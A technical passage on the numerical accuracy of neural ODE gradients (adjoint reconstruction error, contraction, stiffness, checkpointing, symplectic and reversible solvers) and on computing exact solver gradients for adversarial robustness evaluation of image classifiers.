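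Write x for ch. The factor for one Euler step out and back is 1 − x². Better solvers come much closer to 1 when x is small:

| Solver | One step forward and one back | Share of the state after ten and ten, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 − x² | 5.6% |
| Heun | 1 + x⁴/4 | 117% |
| RK4 | 1 + x⁶/72 + x⁸/576 | 100.2% |

This accuracy is lost when the steps are too long for the dynamics. At x = 2.5, RK4 is still stable going forwards and multiplies the state by 0.65 per step. But one step forward and one back multiply the state by about 7, and ten steps forward and ten back multiply it by about 300 million.

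*Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2020) showed the mismatch with MATLAB's ode45 solver at its default settings. The solver failed to retrace the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test equation, or to recover an image after an ODE built on a random 3×3 convolution. The paper also gives a proof that the leading error can cancel only if the layer is the identity map, but the proof adds the forward error at time T to the backward error at time 0 without first carrying the forward error back through the dynamics. The Heun row is a counterexample, because the leading errors of its two passes cancel. The practical conclusion that reconstruction with these solvers is inexact still holds.

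### When a wrong state spoils the gradient

In the linear example, the gradient is correct even though the reconstructed state is 94% too small. The adjoint equation uses the state only to evaluate the Jacobian, and the Jacobian of −cz is −c for every z. Ten adjoint steps multiply a by 0.5¹⁰, which is exactly the derivative of the ten forward steps. An error in the reconstructed state can make the gradient wrong only if f is nonlinear, because only then does the Jacobian depend on the state. With ReLU, the Jacobian depends on which units are active, so a small error in the state changes it only if the error pushes some unit's input across zero, which adds or removes a whole term.

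Adding a nonlinear second component to the decaying state shows the damage:

$$\frac{dz_1}{dt} = -z_1, \qquad \frac{dz_2}{dt} = \tfrac12 (z_1 - 0.2)^2, \qquad L = z_2(T).$$

In one example, the solver starts from z₁(0) = 1 and takes ten Euler steps of 0.5. The derivative of L with respect to z₁(0), which the attacker wants, is 0.467 for the solver and 0.301 for the exact ODE. The adjoint method with stored states gives 0.134, which has the correct sign but is too small because of the index shift. The adjoint method with reconstruction gives −0.172, which has the wrong sign. Early in the true trajectory, z₁ is above 0.2, and raising it raises the loss. The reconstructed z₁ stays at or below 0.06, so the backward pass covers only regions where raising z₁ lowers the loss.

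### Contracting fields

The Euler example might suggest that a better solver solves the problem. In a contracting field it does so only up to a point, because the exact backward equation amplifies errors too. Let δ(t) be a small difference between two trajectories, which evolves as dδ/dt = Jδ. Suppose the field contracts at rate c, in the sense that δᵀJδ ≤ −c‖δ‖² along the trajectory. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\delta\|^2 = 2\,\delta^{\top} J \delta \le -2c\,\|\delta\|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta(T)\| \le e^{-cT}\|\delta(0)\|.$$

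The inequality, read from right to left, means that a small error at time T grows by a factor of at least e^(cT) on the way back to time 0, even if the backward solver is perfect.

For c = 2 and T = 5, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Suppose the state at time T has components of about 1. Single precision stores such a number with a rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which grows to about 0.0013 at time 0 and is probably harmless. An error of 10⁻³, a common solver tolerance, grows to 22, over twenty times the size of the state. The linear estimate no longer holds for an error that large, and the reconstructed trajectory departs from the original. With c = 4, the factor is about 485 million, and rounding error alone ruins the reconstruction.

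The same example can also be viewed as a loss of information. Two inputs whose states start 0.01 apart finish 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which is less than four times the spacing between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. Storing only z(T) therefore preserves the difference between the two states only in the last two binary digits.

The adjoint variable a is much more stable. Running backwards, it follows da/ds = Jᵀa with s = T − t, so it shrinks at the same rate as perturbations shrink going forwards. The gradient goes wrong because the solver multiplies a by Jacobians evaluated at the wrong states. The shrinking also causes a separate problem for adaptive backward solvers, even when the adjoint uses stored states. Kidger's thesis, *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), gives the usual error scale as an absolute tolerance plus a relative tolerance times the size of the state, with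 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ as example values. If the model is confident and a(T) is about 0.01, then in the c = 2 example a(0) is at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is below the absolute tolerance, so the solver can accept an error as large as the gradient. A sign-based attack doesn't depend on the gradient's size, but it does need relative accuracy, which the solver no longer controls at this scale.

Defenders build contracting neural ODEs because contraction shrinks the attacker's perturbation before it reaches the classifier. This is a sound reason to expect robustness, but the reconstructing adjoint is least reliable on contracting dynamics. High robust accuracy measured with this gradient could therefore reflect a robust model, a weak attack, or both. The concern applies to the contractivity-regularised models described earlier, if their attacks used reconstruction, and to SODEF, a defence that trains its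 ODE layer to have stable equilibrium points.

### Stiffness

A differential equation is stiff when it combines very fast and very slow dynamics and the fast part is stable. For example, one component might decay at rate 1 and another at rate 1,000. The fast component soon becomes negligible, and steps of about 0.1 would be small enough for the slow one. But an explicit Euler step of size h multiplies the fast component by 1 − 1,000h, which exceeds 1 in magnitude when h is above 0.002. Any trace of the fast component that remains, even a rounding error, then grows at every step. The solver therefore has to keep its steps tiny long after the fast component has decayed.

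Fronk and Petzold (2024) report in *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Explicit Exponential Integration Methods* that an explicit Runge–Kutta solver needed 2,956,574 evaluations of f for a stiff van der Pol oscillator, while an implicit one needed 7,123. Implicit solvers find each new state by solving an equation that contains it, which takes more computation per step but keeps long steps stable. Fronk and Petzold also warn that a neural ODE can become stiff during training even if its data come from a system that is not stiff.

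Running time backwards reverses the sign of every rate in the state equation, so a mode that decays at rate 1,000 going forwards grows at rate 1,000 going backwards. An implicit solver handles the forward problem, which is stiff but stable, but the backward problem is unstable, and Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) note in *ANODE* that an implicit scheme does not help. A mode that grows quickly going forwards is not stiff, because the solver has to resolve it anyway, but it decays quickly when the state runs backwards, which makes the reconstruction stiff.

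The reconstructing adjoint integrates z and a together, so it faces both cases at once. In backward time its joint system has the Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} -J & 0 \\ * & J^{\top} \end{pmatrix},$$

where the star stands for second derivatives of f. Its eigenvalues are those of J together with their negatives. Any fast rate in the forward model, growing or decaying, therefore turns up in the backward pass with both signs. Storing the states removes the −J block. The adjoint equation is then as stiff and as stable as the forward equation, as Kidger's thesis points out.

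The thesis also cites a stiff test problem from *Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021), on which the reconstructing adjoint failed but the interpolated adjoint and backpropagation through the solver succeeded. The test involved training, which uses weight gradients, but errors in those gradients come from errors in a(t) and z(t), and a(0) is the input gradient.

Fronk and Petzold state that the adjoint method is more prone to instability on stiff problems, but they develop a method only for backpropagation through the solver, so their work does not test the claim. *Reversible molecular simulation for training classical and machine learning force fields* (2024) similarly states that the forward simulation of molecules is stable under normal conditions, but the adjoint equation is not guaranteed to be.

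Storing the forward states does not guarantee an accurate gradient either. In *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs*, Melchers, Crommelin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to correct coarse simulations of two physical equations, one of them both stiff and chaotic. Backpropagation through the solver produced more accurate models than the interpolating adjoint, which uses stored states. The adjoint could also produce good models, but only if the trajectory length was chosen carefully, because its gradient gets less accurate as the trajectory gets longer.

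Backpropagation through the solver also appears to have a weakness on stiff problems. In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations* (2025), Fronk and Petzold prove that with any A-stable solver, meaning one that never amplifies a decaying mode, the gradient with respect to a mode's parameters goes to zero as the mode gets faster. One solver step of size h on dy/dt = λy multiplies y by R(hλ), and the parameter gradient depends on the derivative R′, which typically falls off as 1/|hλ|².

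The input gradient depends on R, so the theorem does not carry over directly. For hλ = −1,000, backward Euler has R = 1/1,001, so the deployed model is insensitive in that direction and a tiny gradient there does not mislead an attacker. The trapezoid rule, also A-stable, has R = −499/501, or about −0.996. Each step flips the sign of a perturbation in the fast direction and barely shrinks it, although the exact ODE would reduce it to almost nothing. An accurate solution of the adjoint equation gives a gradient of practically zero in this direction, so an attacker who relied on it would miss a weakness that the solver created.

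### ANODE's reversal and training experiments

ANODE opened this debate in 2019, a year after Chen and colleagues proposed the reconstructing adjoint. Gholami and colleagues solved equations forward and then backward, and measured how far the state landed from its starting point, relative to its original size. For dz/dt = −100z over unit time, they report that an error of 1% takes about 200,000 steps. The Euler formula above gives 5% at that count and needs a million steps for 1%, so the exact figure must depend on the scheme. Either number is far more than a network layer can practically use. For a rate of −10,000, no number of steps suffices in double precision, because the final state is e^(−10,000) times the initial one. The computer rounds this to zero, and integrating backwards from zero gives zero.

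Reversal was much easier in some of the nonlinear tests. For dz/dt = −max(0, 10z), ode45 recovered the initial state to within 1% in 11 steps and to single-precision accuracy in 211. For dz/dt = max(0, Wz), with W a 100 × 100 random Gaussian matrix, it needed 10,000 steps for single-precision accuracy. The norm of such a matrix grows with the square root of its dimension, and scaling W to a norm of about 1 made the reversal feasible. The magnitude of the weights therefore matters at least as much as the architecture.

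Gholami and colleagues passed an MNIST digit through a single residual block with one randomly initialised convolution by solving the ODE forwards, then solved it backwards from the output. The recovered image looked nothing like the digit. An adaptive RK45 solver did no better, whether the convolution was followed by a ReLU, a leaky ReLU, a Softplus or no activation.

These pictures show that reversal fails, but not that the gradient is wrong. The version with no activation is a linear ODE, so its Jacobian is the same at every state, and the failed reconstruction would not cause gradient errors by making the Jacobian wrong. The weights were also random, and a trained layer may be easier or harder to reverse.

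The training comparison is more direct evidence about the gradient. Gholami and colleagues replaced most blocks of two image classifiers, SqueezeNext and a variant of ResNet-18, with ODE blocks. They trained SqueezeNext on CIFAR-10 with Euler and with a second-order trapezoidal method, and the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Euler. They ran each setup once with Chen and colleagues' adjoint and once with ANODE, which backpropagates through the solver block by block to save memory. ANODE reached higher test accuracy in every setup, though the paper shows the accuracies only as curves. When they used Chen and colleagues' adjoint with RK45, training diverged in the first epoch.

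The two methods use different states and compute different derivatives, so this experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from reconstruction. With one Euler step, reconstruction cannot contribute to the gap, as the −z² example showed. In the paper's own analysis, the gradient inconsistency is proportional to the step size, so large steps are the greater concern. Its abstract nevertheless attributes divergence to inconsistent gradients "for small time step sizes", a phrase that *Same Physics, Different Gradients* quoted in 2026.

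Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 turned into a neural ODE and three runs per method. Their method, which stores the forward states, reached a test error of about 5%. The adjoint method, which reconstructs those states, reached about 10% with DOPRI5 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. Ordinary backpropagation through the whole solver, including its search for step sizes, also reached about 10%, with a smaller batch because of its memory use. Backpropagation doesn't reconstruct the states, so reconstruction error can't explain its result and may not fully explain the adjoint's.

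### Time series and normalizing flows

Onken and Ruthotto also compared the methods outside image classification, on a time-series task where the network learns to reproduce a trajectory with two variables and 30 time points. Backpropagation through a fixed-step RK4 solver took 2.0 milliseconds per training iteration, and the adjoint with adaptive DOPRI5 took 80.5. The RK4 runs also needed about a third as many iterations. Across ten random initialisations, whenever the adjoint run converged, the RK4 run reached the same loss in about 3% of the training time on average. The failed derivative check at iteration 24 comes from this task and is their evidence that poor gradients, as well as slow computation, held the adjoint back.

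The results on continuous normalizing flows, which are neural ODEs that learn a probability density by mapping the data to a normal distribution, are better evidence about training time than about gradient accuracy. Backpropagation through the solver trained faster on every public dataset except the one already mentioned. On MINIBOONE, a particle physics dataset, backpropagation took 3,770 seconds and the adjoint took 36,100. On BSDS300, a set of image patches, backpropagation took 49,700 seconds, and Onken and Ruthotto stopped the adjoint run after nearly nine days. The test losses were close, and the adjoint's were slightly better on two datasets, so its gradients were not inaccurate enough to ruin training.

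A flow has to be invertible to be useful, so Onken and Ruthotto also measured the average distance between a data point and its reconstruction after a forward and a backward solve. This is exactly the error that the reconstructing adjoint depends on. For one flow trained on MINIBOONE, they changed only the solver:

| Solver | Evaluations of f, forward | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| RK4, h = 1.0 | 4 | 0.277 |
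| RK4, h = 0.25 | 16 | 0.00145 |
| RK4, h = 0.05 | 80 | 0.00000034 |
| DOPRI5, relative tolerance 10⁻¹ | 28 | 0.0425 |
| DOPRI5, relative tolerance 10⁻² | 38 | 0.00355 |
| DOPRI5, relative tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 118 | 0.00000022 |

For this model, reconstruction works very well with about a hundred evaluations. But a flow is a favourable case, because its training loss includes the change in volume along the trajectory, which penalises squeezing the data together. A classifier's loss has no such term, and squeezing all images of one class into a small region helps classification.

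### When the adjoint gradient is accurate

Much of the evidence against the adjoint method comes from coarse steps, random weights or stiff systems. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* cites a result that the errors of an adaptive solve and of its sensitivities both shrink in proportion to the tolerance. The constants depend on the Lipschitz constant of f, so a tight tolerance gives an accurate gradient when the dynamics are mild but may help little when they are not. By the contraction estimate above, integrating backwards multiplies an error at time T by only 7.4 when cT = 2, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ leaves a reconstruction error of less than 10⁻⁴.

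Gao and colleagues tested mild dynamics by training their simple, smooth neural ODE with the adjoint method and three solvers, Euler, RK4 and DOPRI5, at widths of 500 and 2,000. Training and test losses fell in the same way with all three, and Gao and colleagues judged the solvers' numerical errors negligible in this setting. Gholami and colleagues also acknowledge that the reconstructing adjoint gave good accuracy on MNIST in Chen and colleagues' original experiments.

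Storing the states removes the reconstruction error and leaves only the error of solving the adjoint equation. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) compared adjoint gradients and backpropagation through the solver with numerical differentiation on ODEs that describe rigid rotations and translations. At the usual step sizes of 1/25 to 1/100, the adjoint gradient was less precise than backpropagation, and its total deviation could be significant, although it was small per dimension. With a checkpoint at every step, the adjoint gradient was very close to the one from backpropagation. According to *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024), the adjoint may introduce small errors and is worth using when memory is short.

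An attacker can therefore rely on the adjoint gradient if the deployed solver runs at a tight tolerance, the product cT is small, and the backward pass reads stored states. These conditions can't be checked from the model's clean accuracy, which depends only on the forward solve. Contraction and stiffness can make the backward integration very inaccurate even when the forward solve is accurate.

### What a wrong gradient does to an attack

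PGD in the ∞-norm uses only the signs of the gradient. Let g be the true input gradient and F the set of pixels whose computed sign is wrong. To first order, one step of size α changes the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \alpha\Big(\sum_i |g_i| - 2\sum_{i\in F}|g_i|\Big).$$

If the pixels with the wrong gradient sign account for a quarter of the gradient's total absolute value, each step makes half the progress it should. At one half the attack makes no progress, and beyond that it lowers the loss. Random numerical noise has little effect on an attack because it mostly flips the signs of coordinates close to zero, which contribute little to the total. Reconstruction error can flip the signs of large coordinates, as it did in the two-component example, because the backward solve evaluates the Jacobian at a different state. In the 2-norm, the increase in loss per step is proportional to the cosine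 of the angle between the computed and true gradients.

Extra attack steps do not help when a gradient sign stays wrong. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the allowed range after four steps. If its sign is wrong at every step, the pixel stays at the wrong edge for the remaining 36 steps of a 40-step attack. Restarts help less than usual because contraction is a property of the model, so the same bias tends to return from every starting point.

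APGD can stall early for the same reason. It halves its step size to correct overshooting, but a shorter step doesn't help if the direction is wrong, so APGD keeps halving until the image barely changes. The loss curve then flattens, as it would on a robust model.

Severe reconstruction errors may produce no usable gradient. If the reconstructed state overflows, the gradient contains infinities or undefined values, which some code replaces with zeros to keep the attack running. The attack then stops changing the affected pixels, and the evaluation still counts the image as correctly classified under attack.

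## Computing the solver's exact gradient with limited memory

Backpropagation through the solver avoids both the reconstruction error and the index shift of the adjoint method. Its drawback is memory use, because the chain rule needs the activations inside f from every evaluation the solver made. An attacker can reduce this by storing a much smaller record of the forward pass and recomputing the activations from it.

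### A memory budget for twenty steps

Suppose the ODE layer's state has 64 channels of 16 × 16 values, which is 16,384 numbers, or 64 KiB in single precision. Suppose also that f is a short stack of convolutions, and that the framework keeps six arrays of this size from each evaluation, or 384 KiB. A DOPRI5 solve with 20 accepted steps evaluates f 120 times, so the stored activations take 45 MiB per image and 5.6 GiB for a batch of 128.

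Suppose the program stores only the state at the start of each step, which takes 20 × 64 KiB, or 1.25 MiB. In the backward pass it recomputes one step at a time from the stored state, so it holds the activations of six evaluations at once, which take another 2.25 MiB. The total is 3.5 MiB per image and 448 MiB for the batch, about thirteen times less. The recomputation adds 120 evaluations of f. If an evaluation and a vector–Jacobian product each take one unit of compute, the gradient takes 360 units instead of 240.

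These counts leave out the solver's working arrays, but measurements show a similar saving. On a generative model with a single ODE layer, *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* reports that full backpropagation through DOPRI5 uses 4,436 MiB of memory, compared with 306 MiB when the program stores one state per step.

### Checkpointing

The general technique is checkpointing, and the stored states are the checkpoints. It works as follows:

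1. Run the solver forward without recording activations, and store the state at chosen times.
2. Compute the loss and backpropagate it through the downstream layers, which gives the gradient with respect to z(T).
3. Rerun the last segment of the solve from its checkpoint, this time recording activations, and backpropagate through it. This gives the gradient with respect to the state at the start of the segment.
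4. Delete the activations and repeat with the segment before, until the gradient reaches z(0).

The solver applies its segments in sequence, so backpropagating through one segment requires nothing from the next except the gradient at their shared boundary. The resulting gradient equals that of full backpropagation if each rerun reproduces the forward pass exactly.

The table below shows how the number of checkpoints affects memory use and computation in the example above. Every setting except the one in the first row keeps one step's activations in memory at a time.

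| Stored in the forward pass | Evaluations of f | Vector–Jacobian products | Memory per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 120 | 120 | 45 MiB |
| All 20 states | 240 | 120 | 3.5 MiB |
| Every fourth state | 420 | 120 | 2.6 MiB |
| z(0) only | 1,380 | 120 | 2.3 MiB |

With only z(0) stored, the program has to start from the beginning for every step, rerunning 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 steps in total. Gholami and colleagues note that this computation grows with the square of the number of steps. With every fourth state stored, the program could instead record a four-step segment at once, which needs only 120 extra evaluations but takes 9.3 MiB. For a model of this size, storing every state is the best choice, because one step's activations take more memory than all 20 states.

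ANODE, the method of Gholami and colleagues, stores the input of each ODE block and recomputes one whole block at a time. This saves memory in a network with many ODE blocks but not in one with a single block, since recomputing that block requires storing all its activations again. When the symplectic adjoint paper tested such a scheme, memory fell from 5,254 to 1,102 MiB with ten ODE layers but stayed at about 4,450 MiB with one.

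When a solve has too many steps to store every state, the number of steps that must be recomputed depends on the placement of the checkpoints. Gholami and colleagues recommend the binomial schedule of Griewank and Walther, which reuses a checkpoint's memory once the backward pass has moved past it. With three checkpoints and 20 steps, even spacing recomputes 77 steps and the binomial schedule recomputes 49. An adaptive solver does not know its number of steps in advance, so it needs an online version that places checkpoints as the solve proceeds. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, timed the online version on a 1,000-step RK4 solve. Their training run took about 5 minutes with 44 checkpoints, 10 minutes with 8 and 254 minutes with 2.

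### The Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint method

An adaptive solver also makes trial steps that it rejects. A framework that records everything keeps the activations of those trials and may record the arithmetic that computes each step size from the previous one. In the example above, five rejected trials would add up to 30 evaluations and 11 MiB per image, although the solver's trajectory includes none of the rejected states.

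The Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint method (ACA) of Zhuang and colleagues checkpoints every step without this waste. The forward solve runs without recording gradients and stores only the accepted times and states. The backward pass repeats each accepted step once from its stored state, backpropagates through it and deletes the activations. ACA treats the step sizes as constants, so it computes the exact gradient of the solver with its accepted steps held fixed and leaves out any dependence of the step sizes on the input.

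Zhuang and colleagues estimate the compute per accepted step as m + 1 for ACA and 2m for plain backpropagation, where m is the average number of trials per accepted step. Their count treats the repeated step and its backward pass as one unit. Counting them separately gives m + 2 for ACA. ACA then takes less compute only when the solver averages more than two trials per accepted step, so memory is its more dependable advantage.

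In their experiments, published in 2020, training the ResNet-18-sized neural ODE on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs took about 9 hours with ACA, 18 with the reconstructing adjoint and more than 30 with plain backpropagation, all on one GTX 1080 Ti. After longer training, ACA still had about half the test error of the other two on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 22.66% with ACA, 30.6% with the adjoint and 29.4% with plain backpropagation. But the final ACA model used a low-order Heun–Euler solver, while the other two used DOPRI5, so the solver may explain part of the gap.

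The ACA paper tested the gradient with respect to the initial state, which an attacker needs, only on a toy problem. For dz/dt = kz with loss z(T)², ACA was closer to the analytical gradient than either alternative. However, the analytical gradient is that of the exact ODE, and an attacker needs the gradient through the deployed solver.

Later comparisons found smaller differences. The symplectic adjoint paper reimplemented ACA in torchdiffeq and trained continuous normalizing flows at tight tolerances. On most datasets, ACA and the reconstructing adjoint reached similar likelihoods. On an MNIST flow, ACA took 7.9 seconds per iteration, compared with 10.1 for the reconstructing adjoint, but used four times the memory. Plain backpropagation did worse than both on three datasets. The paper attributes this to rounding errors that build up when the solver takes very small steps.

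### When the replay differs from the forward pass

Checkpointing gives the wrong gradient if the recomputed step differs from the one the solver took. The most likely cause is wrapping a general-purpose checkpointing function around an adaptive solve. On the rerun, the solver chooses its first step size again and may accept a different sequence of steps, in which case the backward pass differentiates a different function. In the earlier −z² example, going from four Euler steps to ten raised the gradient by about a fifth. Saving the accepted step sizes and replaying them as fixed steps avoids the problem.

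Layers that change between passes cause the same problem. Dropout and added noise need the same random numbers on the replay, so the program must save and restore the random number generator's state. A defence that draws its tolerance at random must reuse the same draw. Batch normalisation in training mode updates its running averages at every evaluation, including those in rejected trials. The forward listing in Zhuang and colleagues' appendix therefore reloads the saved state of f before each trial, but the backward listing does not. In evaluation mode, which an attack on a deployed model should use, the averages are fixed, so batch normalisation does not cause this problem.

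Numerical precision can also change without warning. If the forward pass runs in half precision and the replay in single, or the program stores checkpoints in half precision to save memory, the states differ by up to about 0.05% per component, which can switch a ReLU unit on or off. Some GPU convolutions give slightly different results from run to run, so the symplectic adjoint paper enabled a deterministic version for its physics experiments.

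The program can catch all of these errors with little extra computation by comparing the output of each replayed step with the next stored state. On deterministic hardware, the two should match bit for bit.

### The symplectic adjoint

Even if the solver stores every state, backpropagation must keep the activations of one whole step in memory. These come from six network evaluations for DOPRI5 and twelve for the eighth-order Dormand–Prince method. The symplectic adjoint keeps the activations of only one evaluation at a time.

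The method relies on the conserved product of the adjoint and a small perturbation. If the forward solver has coefficients $a_{ij}$, $b_i$ and $c_i$, the program integrates the adjoint equation over the same steps with a second Runge–Kutta method. This method has the same b and c, and its other coefficients are

$$A_{ij} = b_j\left(1 - \frac{a_{ji}}{b_i}\right).$$

The symplectic adjoint method evaluates each Jacobian at the stage point where the forward solver evaluated f. This conserves the product of the adjoint and the state's sensitivity at every step, so the gradient is exact up to rounding. For Euler's method, it evaluates the Jacobian at the step's input instead of its output, which removes the index shift. The formula fails for DOPRI5 because $b_2 = 0$, so the paper derives a replacement for that stage.

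Mathematically, this is the chain rule in another form. The memory saving comes from the order of the computation. For each step, the program:

- recomputes the stage points from the stored state and keeps them without activations,
- goes through the stages from last to first, evaluating f once more at each one with recording on,
- computes the vector–Jacobian product and deletes the activations before moving on.

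In the 20-step example, this stores 26 state-sized arrays and the activations of one evaluation, which total 2 MiB per image. It evaluates f three times per stage, so it uses 480 units of compute in total, compared with 360 for checkpointing at every step.

Saving 1.5 MiB per image hardly justifies a third more compute, but the symplectic adjoint saves more memory as f and the number of stages grow. On the MNIST flow, it used 1,079 MiB and took 9.4 seconds per iteration, while ACA used 4,332 MiB and took 7.9 seconds. With an eighth-order solver on the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a model of waves, full backpropagation used 694 MiB, ACA used 648 and the symplectic adjoint used 80.

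*Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* also varied the tolerance on one flow. The reconstructing adjoint worked well only at absolute tolerances below 10⁻⁴ and became unstable above that, while the symplectic adjoint still performed well at 10⁻⁴ and tolerably up to 10⁻². This is useful to attackers because a deployed classifier may run at a loose tolerance that they cannot change.

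### Reversible solvers

A reversible solver needs no checkpoints because each of its steps has an exact algebraic inverse. The program stores only the solver's final state, recovers the earlier states one by one, and applies the chain rule to each step. In 2021, Zhuang and others followed ACA with MALI, which uses a reversible integrator called asynchronous leapfrog. That year, Kidger and others proposed a reversible version of Heun's method. Both methods are second-order, and McCallum and Foster write that low order and poor stability limit their practical use.

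McCallum and Foster's construction makes any single-step solver reversible. Let $\Psi_h(z)$ be the increment that the base solver adds to z in a step of size h. The reversible version carries two copies of the state, u and v, which both start at the layer's input:

$$u_{n+1} = \mu u_n + (1-\mu) v_n + \Psi_h(v_n), \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - \Psi_{-h}(u_{n+1}).$$

The constant μ, between 0 and 1, couples the copies. To go back, the program computes

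$$v_n = v_{n+1} + \Psi_{-h}(u_{n+1}), \qquad u_n = \frac{u_{n+1} - (1-\mu)v_n - \Psi_h(v_n)}{\mu}.$$

For dz/dt = −z² with an Euler base step of 0.25 and μ = 0.99, the forward step takes an input of 0.8 to u = 0.64 and v = 0.6976. The backward step recovers v = 0.6976 + 0.25 × 0.64² = 0.8, then u = (0.64 − 0.008 + 0.16)/0.99 = 0.8. An ordinary Euler step backwards from 0.64 gives 0.742. Both copies start at the layer's input, so the attacker adds the gradients with respect to u₀ and v₀ to get the gradient with respect to z(0).

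A reversible solver gives an attacker the exact gradient only if the deployed model uses the same solver. If the model runs ordinary DOPRI5, a reversible DOPRI5 computes a slightly different function, so its gradient only approximates the model's.

The main weakness of reversible solvers is stability. McCallum and Foster note that asynchronous leapfrog and reversible Heun are not linearly stable for any step size, so their solutions to dz/dt = −cz do not decay as they should. McCallum and Foster's own method is stable for short enough steps. With Euler as the base, the condition is ch < 1 − μ, and they recommend μ between 0.99 and 0.999. At μ = 0.99 and c = 2, the step must be shorter than 0.005, whereas plain Euler is stable up to 1. A smaller μ permits longer steps but amplifies errors more, because the backward recursion divides by μ at every step.

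In one of their tests, on data from a chaotic double pendulum, an adaptive reversible solver took 445 steps on average, and the ordinary solver took between 417 and 434. The stability limit evidently didn't force extra steps there. The result may not carry over to a strongly contracting classifier, though, because a pendulum is a very different system.

Contraction also limits the accuracy of the backward pass. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), which applies the same idea to networks that compute a fixed point, describes the reconstruction as exact up to floating-point precision. In a contracting field, however, rounding errors still grow by a factor of at least e^(cT) during the backward pass. The reversible solver avoids the much larger solver error, so only rounding errors grow. This is accurate enough when cT = 10 but not when cT = 20.

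McCallum and Foster report that training with the reversible RK4 solver took 2.2 minutes on the 1,000-step problem, less than half the time taken with 44 checkpoints. They did not test storing all 1,000 states, which would have been easy because the states were tiny. For a 20-step DOPRI5 solve, the reversible version would take 720 units of compute, against 360 for checkpointing at every step, because it calls the base solver twice per step. It would reduce memory only from 3.5 to 2.4 MiB.

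More recent work gives up exact inversion to keep an ordinary explicit solver. According to *Explicit and Effectively Symmetric Runge-Kutta Methods* (2025), a Runge–Kutta method whose backward step exactly undoes its forward step must be implicit, but the paper's explicit schemes (EES) come close. *Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (2026) applies them to diffusion models and describes a three-stage scheme that is second-order accurate but undoes its own steps to fifth order. For the linear test equation y′ = cy with step size h, these conditions imply that one step forward and one back multiply the state by 1 − x⁶/64, where x = ch. Ten steps each way at x = 0.5 therefore recover 99.8% of the initial state, which is about as accurate as RK4 with one fewer evaluation per step.

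*Explicit and Effectively Symmetric Schemes for Neural SDEs on Lie Groups* (2025) describes the backward pass for effectively symmetric schemes. The program recovers the previous state with a reverse step and then backpropagates through the solver's stages. This applies the chain rule to the solver's own steps, but the recovered states are slightly wrong, so the gradient is approximate. *Rex* (2025), which constructs exactly reversible solvers, also distinguishes such approximate gradients from exact ones.

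### Implicit steps for stiff models

On a stiff problem, an explicit solver can take so many steps that even checkpointing becomes impractical. Fronk and Petzold tested an explicit solver on the van der Pol oscillator that needed 422,442 time points and an implicit one that needed 857. At 64 KiB per state, checkpoints for an equally stiff image layer would take 26 GiB per image with the explicit solver and 54 MiB with the implicit one.

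An implicit step finds the new state as the root of an equation $g(z_n, z_{n+1}) = 0$, usually with several Newton iterations. Backpropagating through the iterations is expensive, and Fronk and Petzold call it numerically unstable. They use the implicit function theorem instead, which gives the derivative directly at the root:

$$\frac{\partial z_{n+1}}{\partial z_n} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_{n+1}}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_n}.$$

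For backward Euler, $g = z_{n+1} - z_n - h f(z_{n+1})$, and the backward pass solves one linear system per step:

$$\big(I - hJ(z_{n+1})^{\top}\big)\,\lambda_n = \lambda_{n+1}.$$

The program needs only the states, not the activations from the Newton iterations. An iterative linear solver uses vector–Jacobian products and never builds the full Jacobian, which would take 1 GiB of memory per image for a state of 16,384 numbers.

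The formula assumes that Newton's method has converged, and Fronk and Petzold warn that an imprecise root gives inaccurate gradients. If the attacked model stops the iteration early, it computes a different function from the one the theorem differentiates. For example, a model that takes one backward Euler step of size 1 on dz/dt = −z² from 0.8, with a single Newton iteration starting at the input, returns 0.554, although the true root is 0.525. Backpropagating through the iteration gives the exact gradient of the model's output, 0.574, while the theorem's formula at the returned state gives 0.474.

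Fronk and Petzold found that implicit solvers failed to train a neural ODE on the stiff van der Pol oscillator, while integrating factor Euler, an explicit exponential method, succeeded. It computes the Jacobian L at the initial state and applies the matrix exponential of hL at every step. An attacker who changes z(0) also changes L, so the exact gradient involves second derivatives of f, and treating L as a constant gives only an approximation. The matrix exponential also requires too much computation for the method to be practical on image-sized states.

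*Semi-Implicit Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) treats a linear part of f implicitly and the rest explicitly. Each step then requires solving a linear system instead of running Newton's method, so the accuracy of the gradient depends on the linear solver.

### Choosing a method

For most image classifiers with an explicit solver, storing every accepted state and replaying the accepted steps is a good default. It gives the exact gradient, reruns each step at most once, and needs no change to the deployed model. Other methods are worth using when f is very large, the solve is very long, or the solver is implicit. In the table, "exact" means up to rounding, with an adaptive solver's accepted step sizes held fixed.

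| Deployed solver and depth | Memory needed | Method | Gradient of the deployed solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, few steps | Activations of every evaluation | Backpropagation through the accepted steps | Exact |
| Explicit, tens to thousands of steps | One state per step and one step's activations | Checkpointing at every step, as in ACA | Exact |
| Explicit, with many stages or a large f | One state per step, one step's stage points and one evaluation's activations | Symplectic adjoint | Exact |
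| Explicit, with too many steps to store every state | A few states and one step's activations | Binomial or online checkpointing | Exact, with repeated recomputation |
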